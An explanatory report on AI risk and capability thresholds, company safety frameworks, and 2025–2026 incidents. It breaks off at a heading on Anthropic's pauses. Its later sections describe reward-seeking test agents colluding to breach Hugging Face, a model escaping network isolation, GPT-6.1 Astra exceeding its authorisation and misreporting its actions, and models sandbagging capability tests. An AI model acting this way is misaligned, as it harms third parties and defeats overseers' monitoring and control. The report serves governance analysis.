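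Even a perfect model of one kind of attack would not give a company its total cyber risk. Murray and colleagues wanted a total that decision-makers could compare with a limit, but found they could get credible estimates only for narrow scenarios. They suggest modelling a representative set of scenarios and translating the overall limit into a limit for each. In the worked example, the 5 points might also have to cover attacks by states and lone hackers. If criminal groups were allotted half, or 2.5 points, Model A would only just pass, since it adds about 2.2.

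Murray and colleagues also review measures that other researchers have tried. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) look at how far AI reduces the resources needed for an attack's bottlenecks, which they define as steps that take at least 10% of the attacker's resources. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) sort risks into bands that each span orders of magnitude, which is cruder but easier for the experts. For biological weapons, Righetti (2025) supposes that an uplift study found AI increased the share of science undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, then asks how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would become.

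In 2026, Anterola and colleagues moved from modelling risks to proposing thresholds. They suggest a minimum capability threshold for cyber risk, although important quantities behind it remain uncertain. Their basis for a biological weapons threshold is weaker, because data are scarce and they lack expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage. For AI that automates AI research, they propose a simpler threshold based on how much faster AI progress becomes. They also list which inputs rest on outside evidence and which are assumptions that experts have yet to check, so critics can see which inputs to examine first.

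*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* argues for building thresholds from several elements, because a combination is more specific and easier to quantify than any single element. These could include a model's capabilities, its safeguards and how the company deploys it. The paper proposes combining them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities in which evidence about one factor changes the estimates for others. Such a threshold would come closer to using a risk threshold directly, because a company would have to assess much more than a test score before each release.

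### What a company gains and loses by fixing a score

Once the company in the example has written 35% into its safety framework, it has a trigger it can measure. Running a benchmark on each new model takes little effort, whereas working through a single risk scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Governments and other outsiders can also run the benchmark, and can repeat it if they disagree with the company about whether a model scored 34% or 36%. That is much easier than settling whether the model adds 4 points of risk or 6.

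But the people who later decide on a release will see the score and not the estimate behind it. Unless the company publishes its risk model, they may not know that the analysts assumed fifty criminal groups, or that a model at the threshold was expected to add almost 4 points of risk, and outsiders can't tell whether the company meant to accept 5 extra points or 20. This also makes it easier for the company to get away with a low estimate, which it has reasons to want.

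Some capability thresholds may not be based on a risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting these thresholds seemed to ask mostly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. A threshold set this way might be far too strict or far too lax, yet it would be worded much like one based on a careful risk model.

A fixed score also goes out of date. Suppose that two years later the number of criminal groups has doubled to a hundred, for reasons unrelated to the company. The yearly chance of a major attack is now 18.1% even without a new model. If a model that scores just under 35% still draws in a tenth more groups and raises each group's chance to about 0.26%, as originally estimated, the yearly chance rises by 6.6 points to 24.8%. The model passes the test even though it exceeds the risk limit on which the company based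 the test.

Changes of this kind are normal in cybercrime. Murray and colleagues cite the Cl0p ransomware gang, which was known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' data but now increasingly just steals it. They warn that data more than a year old may not reflect the current situation, and that analysts will have to keep updating and replacing their risk models. Defenders change too, often by adopting AI. The nine cyber models leave this out, on the assumption that attackers will adopt AI faster. If defenders catch up, a threshold could become stricter than the company intended and hold back useful AI models for little benefit.

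When most new models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, the company can no longer use it to distinguish a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one. The company then needs a harder test and a new estimate of what scores on that test mean.

The baseline can move as well. If a company counts only the risk that its model adds to what is already available, every release by a competitor raises the baseline for the next model. Five models in a row could each add 4 points and stay under a 5-point limit, while the total risk rose by 20 points. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A company could instead compare every model with what was available in a fixed year, such as 2023. This prevents risk creep but could hold back a careful company while less careful ones go ahead.

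A company could deal with much of this by redoing the estimate every year, but the work is expensive, and as long as models pass the test, nobody who wants to release them has a reason to ask for it. Koessler and colleagues propose also estimating risk directly at the time of release, which would have revealed the 6.6 points in the example.

### Whether the estimates are good enough

This assumes that someone can estimate the risk at least roughly. Koessler and colleagues regard the difficulty of estimating it as the main argument against risk thresholds. There have been few incidents to learn from, the worst harms are rare by nature, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies and governments.

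Risk is hard to estimate even for cybercrime, which ought to be one of the easier cases because attacks happen every day. Murray and colleagues found that attackers publish little about their failures, victims hide attacks to protect their reputations, and different sources give very different values for the same statistic. Their method also probably understates the total risk if much of it comes from rare, enormous losses. And if the capability tests underestimate a model, because the testers did too little or the model deliberately underperformed, the estimates for every scenario will be too low.

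People who doubt the estimates often question the comparison with nuclear power and aviation. At the AI Action Summit in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, brought together experts from both industries and AI companies. According to the OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit* (2025), participants said it would be hard to set similarly precise limits for AI, because the systems are new, constantly changing and usable for almost anything. But others pointed out that the nuclear industry was still new when people started to discuss thresholds for it.

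This is a good answer to the point about novelty. Nuclear regulators also still use expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants, much as SaferAI does for cyberattacks. The answer is weaker against the Frontier Model Forum's point that aviation's methods deal mostly with accidental failures, while AI companies worry more about deliberate misuse. Criminals, unlike mechanical faults, look for a way around a filter that blocks them, so its success rate this year is a poor guide to next year's.

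An estimate with a moderate error is often still on the correct side of the limit, but in the ransomware scenario the uncertainty was a factor of ten. Estimates that rough are good enough to tell when a model is far above or below a limit, but not when it is close to the limit, which is where a company is most likely to argue for release.

A company that relies on capability thresholds alone still needs a view of how likely and how severe the harm would be, because someone has to decide that a score of 30% is acceptable and 60% is not. Capability tests are more reliable than risk estimates, so they are better at showing whether a model has reached 35%, but that reliability doesn't help anyone decide whether the threshold should be 35%. Several participants at the summit session said that translating between risk and capability is itself a challenge, and warned that numbers can hide the value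 judgements in any decision about what is safe enough.

Numerical predictions have the advantage that they can be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and nothing of the kind happens, its makers have to revise it, whereas a prediction that damage will increase "significantly" is hard to refute. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before uplift studies and then compare them with the results. They also expect that once AI models can solve all the tasks on a second hacking benchmark, BountyBench, ransomware groups will carry out many more attacks that both encrypt and steal data, enough for security firms to notice. It would still be hard to tell how much of the increase was due to AI, because the models and the criminals' methods are changing at the same time.

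## What AI companies' written rules require at a threshold

A company that has chosen a test score as a threshold still has to commit to doing something when a model exceeds it. Companies make these commitments in their safety frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all rewritten theirs since the beginning of 2025, so older summaries of them may well be wrong.

Frameworks show what companies promised, but they are poor evidence of what the companies did. For example, OpenAI's published rules could not have shown anyone a gap in its monitoring that was reported after a breach in July 2026. During a test that month, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model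 because it had underestimated what the model could do.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI set two capability thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it would make existing dangers much worse, for instance by giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. It reaches Critical if it would create an unprecedented danger, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a new biological threat.

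OpenAI chose these levels with risk in mind. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. But it doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept, so outsiders can't tell whether the limit is 1% or 0.001%.

Most of the levels are hard to measure directly. One test for Critical in cybersecurity is whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI does not say how many. One of the two definitions of Critical self-improvement includes numbers. AI would have to produce an advance as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. The model would have been speeding up research for months by the time anyone had measured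 it.

For its routine tests, OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. If a model scores below them, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, may decide that no further action is needed. If the model scores higher, the committee can accept the result or ask for deeper research. The committee reaches its conclusion by "holistic judgment", so the score informs the finding without determining it.

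OpenAI's requirements at the High level depend on the area. If a model is High in biology, OpenAI must protect it against theft, and must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. If a model is High in cybersecurity, then before staff use it on a large scale, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model misbehaving. If a model is High in self-improvement, the only specific requirement is better security.

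At the Critical level, OpenAI's rule in all three areas is to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause development. Taken literally, though, the rule would let OpenAI end the halt just by writing down the safeguards it considers necessary. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards while developing a Critical model, but version 2 contains no Critical standard for judging them and gives examples of safeguards only for the High level.

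OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. But it concluded on 7 August 2026 that a model called Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and it didn't announce that it would revise the framework until 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) both set out the safeguards that such a model needs and declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI may have had good reasons for both judgements, but the purpose of setting a standard in advance is to avoid deciding what is required at the same time as deciding whether a model meets it.

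Version 2 still appears to be in force. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new steps the company has added around it. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before it is released to the public.

Below the Critical level, and for release at any level, the decision depends on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what this phrase means in practice when it announced version 2 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the new version's clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't mention how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work. It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

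The objection seems right. OpenAI promises to choose a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard, but it chooses them as it prepares each deployment. Under version 2, it could call a filter sufficient whether the filter stops 99% of attempts to misuse a model or 90%. If criminals make 1,000 attempts, a 99% filter lets 10 through and a 90% filter lets 100 through.

The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk, though the board of directors can reverse that decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process. The chief executive can therefore override an inconvenient rule or approve a new one, and only the board can prevent either.

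OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under it, a harm is severe if a single incident kills more than 50 people or does more than $1bn of damage, a far lower threshold than in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI commits to estimating the probability of harm as well as its severity, except for the risk that models manipulate people. If the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model without adding more safeguards.

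This rule has the form of a risk threshold that the company uses directly, but OpenAI states it without putting a figure on "acceptable" risk. OpenAI judges the risk using tiers that describe capability, and the top cybersecurity tier repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This makes the rule stricter, because weak tests then count against release instead of in favour of it.

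### Anthropic before and after February 2026

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter requirements for more capable models. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to "deploy or store" a model only if the model was far enough below the next capability threshold for level 2 safeguards to be appropriate, or if it had passed the threshold and Anthropic had put the level 3 safeguards in place and tested the model again.

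Because the rule uses the word "store", it applies to a model as soon as the model exists. A rule about release alone would let the company keep the model and use it internally, even though a thief could steal the weights.

Even under this version, if Anthropic found that a model needed level 3 safeguards but could not implement them immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were ready. It could therefore proceed with temporary measures if it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

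On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a safety roadmap and rules for "Risk Reports", including when Anthropic writes them, what it may redact and how outsiders review them. The AI Safety Levels, once central to the policy, now appear in an appendix of notes. Another appendix contains the commitments about competitors.

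Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite drew on more than two years of experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. It wanted to keep what had worked and to increase "the transparency and accountability of our decision-making". A Risk Report could help with that, because outside reviewers can challenge an optimistic estimate, and employees and journalists can ask why Anthropic went ahead despite a worrying one. But a report only informs the decision to go ahead, whereas the old rule, with its exception for interim measures, was meant to determine it.

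Anthropic has kept revising the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. The company publishes marked-up copies showing what changed between versions. These are useful to outsiders because, as Zhu found, companies' own accounts of their revisions leave out many of the material changes.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, relies on capability thresholds much like OpenAI's, called "Critical Capability Levels". At these levels, a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards. The company's *Frontier safety* page describes testing for them throughout a model's life and preparing plans to ensure that severe risks "are mitigated" when a model reaches one.

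Google DeepMind also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, as it explained when it published version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025). This is sensible, because a company that waits until the threshold to start work on safeguards will have a dangerous model and no safeguards ready. The company said in the same post that its assessments end in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", which suggests a go or no-go decision.

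Google DeepMind makes those determinations itself. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, judged the new version an improvement, partly because it added a set of "Tracked Capability Levels" and a stricter security standard. But the review called the new section on governance thin and said the framework still relies on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". It also noted that this was the company's only update without a press release. Google DeepMind did add a note about the new levels to its earlier post.

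In version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promised to stop development if it could not mitigate a critical risk. OpenAI's rule for its Critical level is similar, but it requires OpenAI to stop until it has specified adequate safeguards, while Meta could continue until it concluded that no safeguards would be adequate. Only OpenAI's rule therefore requires a halt when nobody knows whether the safeguards would work.

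Meta has since replaced that version with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. Meta derives what it calls risk thresholds from those outcomes. Starting from an outcome makes it clearer what the company wants to prevent, but a complete risk threshold also needs a probability for that outcome.

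xAI has gone through three versions in under a year. In August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) offered "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize" to manage risk. The numbers would have made the triggers easy to check, but a company that "may" use a threshold can also leave it unused without breaking its word.

By December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) sorted the company's tests into three groups: how easily users can abuse a model, whether the model has worrying tendencies such as deceiving people, and what dangerous abilities it has. Only the last group measures capability. Results in the other two depend heavily on training and safeguards, so they come closer to measuring the risk of the finished product. But a company can improve those results by teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests, which offers little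 protection if someone steals the weights and trains the refusals away.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) follows the EU's Code of Practice in its treatment of risks. xAI undertakes to keep checking whether new kinds of risk meet its "significance and severity thresholds" and to update its controls accordingly. These thresholds settle which risks the company manages, which is a different matter from whether it may release a particular model.

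The table compares the companies' rules. It includes Anthropic's policy from before the rewrite and uses version 1.1 of Meta's rules, which contains the promise to stop.

| Framework | Is the trigger measurable? | Risk or capability? | What must happen, and when | What lets the company proceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Partly: test scores, then a committee's judgement | Capability | High: safeguards before release and, for cyber, before large-scale internal use. Critical: halt development until safeguards are specified | Finding the safeguards sufficient, accepting the remaining risk, or adjusting requirements after a rival's release |
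| Anthropic, before 2026 | Partly: capability assessments | Capability | Level 3 safeguards before deploying or storing the model | Interim measures that bring risk to "acceptable levels" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Less clearly: written Risk Reports | Mainly overall risk | Risk Reports, with rules for publication and outside review | Lack of a significant lead over a competitor |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Partly: tests throughout the model's life | Capability | Plans to mitigate severe risks when a model reaches a critical level | Its own finding that the risk is acceptable |
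| Meta, version 1.1 | Partly: how far a model helps an attacker | Capability, though Meta calls it risk | Critical: stop development if Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Finding that it can mitigate the risk |
| xAI, August 2025 to xAI, June 2026 | Numbers in 2025, but optional | Mixed: abilities, tendencies and ease of abuse | Updated controls when new kinds of risk prove serious enough | Thresholds that xAI "may" use |

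None of these rules ties a decision to a specific probability of a specific harm. Someone inside the company also has to make at least one judgement, usually about whether the safeguards are good enough, before a test result leads to the consequence.

### When a competitor goes first

OpenAI and Anthropic both make their commitments depend partly on what other companies do. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own required safeguards in that area. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

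OpenAI argues that a release of this kind could raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, so its own safeguards would achieve less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's filters stop 95% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose filters stop only 60%. Most criminals would use the competitor's model. If OpenAI then relaxed its filters to stop 80% of these requests, few extra attacks would follow, and its customers would have fewer legitimate requests refused.

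But the same reasoning would support 70%, or even 61%, as long as criminals had no reason to prefer OpenAI's model. The conditions stop OpenAI from being as careless as the competitor, but they still let it accept more risk because the competitor was careless. They also allow risk to rise gradually, because the competitor has just raised the baseline.

Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less noticed way. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The conditions for a formal adjustment, including the public admission, do not apply to this judgement, so OpenAI could take account of a careless competitor without invoking the adjustment clause.

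Anthropic's change goes further, because it affects whether the company stops at all. A serious argument for it is that pausing alone may achieve little, even if every company would prefer a joint pause to a race. If one of three companies with equally dangerous models pauses for six months while the others continue, people who want to misuse a model can still use the other two companies' models, so the danger may hardly fall. The company that paused loses revenue, and perhaps also its best researchers and its influence over regulation.

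But if the three companies are equally advanced, none has a significant lead, so a rule like Anthropic's would not require any of them to pause. The commitment binds only a company that is well ahead, which would lose the least by waiting, and does not apply in a close race, when the pressure to neglect safety is greatest. The company must also judge how large its lead is, often without knowing what its competitors have developed but not yet released.

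Transformer headlined its article on Anthropic's change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). That was too gloomy as a forecast, because OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its training for two weeks that summer. According to Fortune, this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. The headline is fairer as a description of what Anthropic had promised, since a company that may pause if it chooses has not committed to pausing.

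A company worried about pausing alone could promise to stop at a given level if its main competitors promised to stop there too, instead of making its promise depend on its own lead. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI proposed something similar in November 2026. OpenAI called on the leading developers to adopt shared capability thresholds and to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage.

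The proposal would first require evidence that people can monitor a model's behaviour well enough. OpenAI suggested measuring progress with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Developers can measure perplexity precisely, but it does not directly indicate any particular harm, so companies would still need a risk model to decide where to set the thresholds. Until competitors accept the proposal, OpenAI's framework keeps its clause about their releases.

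### How outsiders rate the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, has reviewers grade AI companies in six areas. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led in five of the six areas. The institute credited Anthropic's relatively strong transparency, comparatively established framework, technical research and governance. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral received failing grades, and Mistral came last.

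Anthropic earned its top grade five months after it dropped the pledge to pause. The grade may still be correct, because the index compares companies with each other, and Anthropic could be ahead of the rest even after weakening its main rule. But the grade does not show that Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model.

The exception was risk assessment, where OpenAI led because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Those are reasons to trust its estimates more, but they have little bearing on what it does when the estimated risk is high, so a company could lead this category even if it overrode every threshold it had set.

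*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assesses each company's framework against 65 weighted criteria. It adapts these from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, following the approach of Campos and colleagues. The comparison is demanding because operators in those industries often have to meet numerical limits that AI companies have not adopted.

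However, a framework can get a high weighted total even if its thresholds aren't connected to decisions. Suppose that connection counts for 5% of the total. A framework that scores 90% on everything else and zero on the connection would total about 86%. Another that scores 60% on everything, including the connection, would total only 60% but would be more likely to stop a release. To tell whether a framework can stop a release, readers need separate scores for the trigger, the consequence and the exceptions, because a failure in any one of them is enough to disconnect the threshold from the decision.

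METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* takes a simpler approach and compares which elements, such as capability thresholds, twelve companies' policies share. This shows what the industry agrees on, but two companies can both have a capability threshold when only one of them has to stop at it. The comparison also uses version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy and version 2.2 of Anthropic's, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

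## What companies did as models reached thresholds, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each reported that a new model had come close to one of their published thresholds, or might have crossed it. They released all of these models, mostly with extra safeguards. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also withheld models and stopped training, often without citing a threshold. Almost everything outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies themselves.

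### Precautionary ratings

In February 2025 Google DeepMind published a capability level at which a model could significantly help with high-impact cyberattacks, and that spring it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro against it. Google said in its technical report that the model had not reached the level but had passed a lower "alert threshold", which meant that a later version might reach the level within months. The company tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards. It didn't withdraw the model, which people were already using, and its framework didn't require it to.

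In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide which safeguards Claude Opus 4 needed. Its published policy required level 3 safeguards for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use weapons such as biological ones. In one trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Claude as with the internet alone. Anthropic reported that it had not established that the model was over the threshold but could no longer rule it out. Under the policy then in force, that doubt was enough to require level 3 safeguards, so Anthropic released the model with filters against weapons-related requests and tighter security for the weights.

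OpenAI published its High thresholds for biology and cybersecurity in April 2025. In June, when its models were still approaching the biology threshold, it set out plans for stronger biological safeguards, as *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology. OpenAI said this was a precaution, as it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

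All three companies acted on what a model might be able to do, without waiting for proof. But a precautionary rating costs a company little if the safeguards are ready by launch day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that treating a model as High costs a company $20m in extra computing and annoyed customers, while holding it back for six months would cost $2bn. The company's willingness to pay the $20m is very weak evidence that it would accept the $2bn cost.

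### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. These organisations were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers could. Anthropic stated in the model's system card, the document in which a company reports its tests, that the decision to limit access did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy contained no cyber threshold that would have required Anthropic to withhold the model.

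The restriction probably reduced Anthropic's lead over its competitors. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a techtrenches.dev blog post by a critic of the company, cites an October message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought this had likely used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Nobody outside Anthropic can check the size of that lead, but four months is longer than any delay a company has attributed to a published threshold.

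Limiting access also didn't give Anthropic full control over who used the model. According to the same post, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

### The Hugging Face breach

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated the breach and reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed were isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

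No release decision could have prevented this, because OpenAI was still testing. Its framework did set requirements for large-scale use by staff. But OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on staff use and on its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It had not extended monitoring to every run in which a model could use tools, and this test was not monitored.

After the breach, OpenAI tested the production safeguards it had at the time of the event and concluded that they would have prevented it. It also built a new test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, adding decoys that a model could attack instead of solving the task. Its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the decoys in 56% of runs without production safeguards. That result would have given OpenAI a strong reason to isolate the agents better if it had been available in June, but OpenAI designed the test only after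 the breach.

A company has to test a model to learn whether it is above a capability threshold, so if safeguards start only after the result, the test runs without them. Testers also switch some safeguards off, because a model that refuses to hack will get a misleadingly low score. It is safer to assume that every new model is above the threshold until tests show otherwise, and to rely on isolation and monitoring in the meantime.

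Other companies disclosed similar incidents. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by Rep. Lieu's office.

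As soon as OpenAI learned of the breach, it stopped its most capable models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each piece of work before letting it resume. OpenAI took these steps because of the breach, although no model had crossed a threshold.

### Astra

OpenAI's next big decision did involve a threshold. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would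 slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework".

OpenAI's halt is the clearest case of a published threshold forcing a company to act. OpenAI had published the definition of Critical and the duty to halt long before it had a model that might qualify, and it applied them before it was sure the model did. The halt was only partial because the rule was worded loosely enough for the company to set out new security controls and continue the work that met them. On 18 August, some of Astra's training and tests were running, while "a significant number" of other workloads were still on hold.

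The cause of the two-week training pause that OpenAI announced that day is less clear. The pause applied to the latest models that OpenAI meant to release, and covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the breach and Astra's possible rating, but in its September account it described the pause only as a response to the breach. It held back its largest training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

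OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and it said that securing its research systems caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert-led tests, Astra had built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system. It also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it made a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While taking it, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported.

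In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. In tests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Out of 1,000 such requests, Astra would answer 85 and Sol 410, before any other filters were applied. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI had not published a passing score to compare it with. Astra is also more capable at hacking, and if each of its answers does more than about five times as much harm as one from Sol, the total harm by this route increases despite the higher refusal rate.

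OpenAI started to release Astra two days later, 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw defensive cybersecurity as a crucial source of revenue, so limiting access probably cost it some business. But the restriction also allowed for a product aimed at defenders, the customers OpenAI was courting. By 5 November, *Safety*, a list of OpenAI's announcements, included a new product named GPT-6 Cyber.

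Later evidence raised doubts about one of OpenAI's reasons for confidence. The company called Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one most likely to act as people intend, and reported that it never went for the decoys in the ExploitGym test. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. According to The Next Web, Astra did so in 29.2% of runs with OpenAI's cyber filters off, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The results are compatible, because the tests were different and Astra's users get it with the filters on. But a company that had run only the institute's test would have found it much harder to call Astra its most aligned model.

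### The September stop and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September a research model that OpenAI was training got around its network isolation and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes, Mint reports, but the run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The halt lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's summary of an account OpenAI published in November. OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

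OpenAI's September stop was again a response to an incident, and no capability threshold was involved. It may still have been a harder choice than some of the earlier ones. In an essay quoted in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI said the stop put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It did not say how large the disadvantage was.

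On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. In tests it sometimes went ahead with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and misreported its actions, all more often than its predecessor. Jain told CBS News that the model was also less "lazy", and that OpenAI had found a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits.

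The reports do not connect "the bar" to any published threshold. OpenAI's framework rates models by their dangerous abilities, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved. The closest published rule is OpenAI's 1 September requirement that safeguards for a model with Astra's abilities prevent unauthorised actions as well as misuse. That requirement could have covered GPT-6.1 Astra too, but it doesn't specify how often a model may exceed its authorisation, so nobody could have worked out from it that this model would fail.

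OpenAI may have had an internal limit. In its September account, it said it had strengthened its "alignment training and thresholds" after the breach, but it didn't give the thresholds. If the bar was one of them, OpenAI may have set a limit in advance and kept to it, as thresholds are meant to make companies do. But outsiders can't check when it set the limit or how far the model fell short, so the decision belongs with those made without a published threshold.

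Another reason not to read too much into this decision is that safety and OpenAI's commercial interests at least partly favored the same choice for GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that ignores instructions and lies about its work is a bad product, and OpenAI's customers would have been the first to suffer.

OpenAI also gave up less than the word "shelved" suggests. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), it expects to train the same base model further and use it for new models in the GPT-6 series. The September stop did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra.

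### Anthropic's pauses of November 2026

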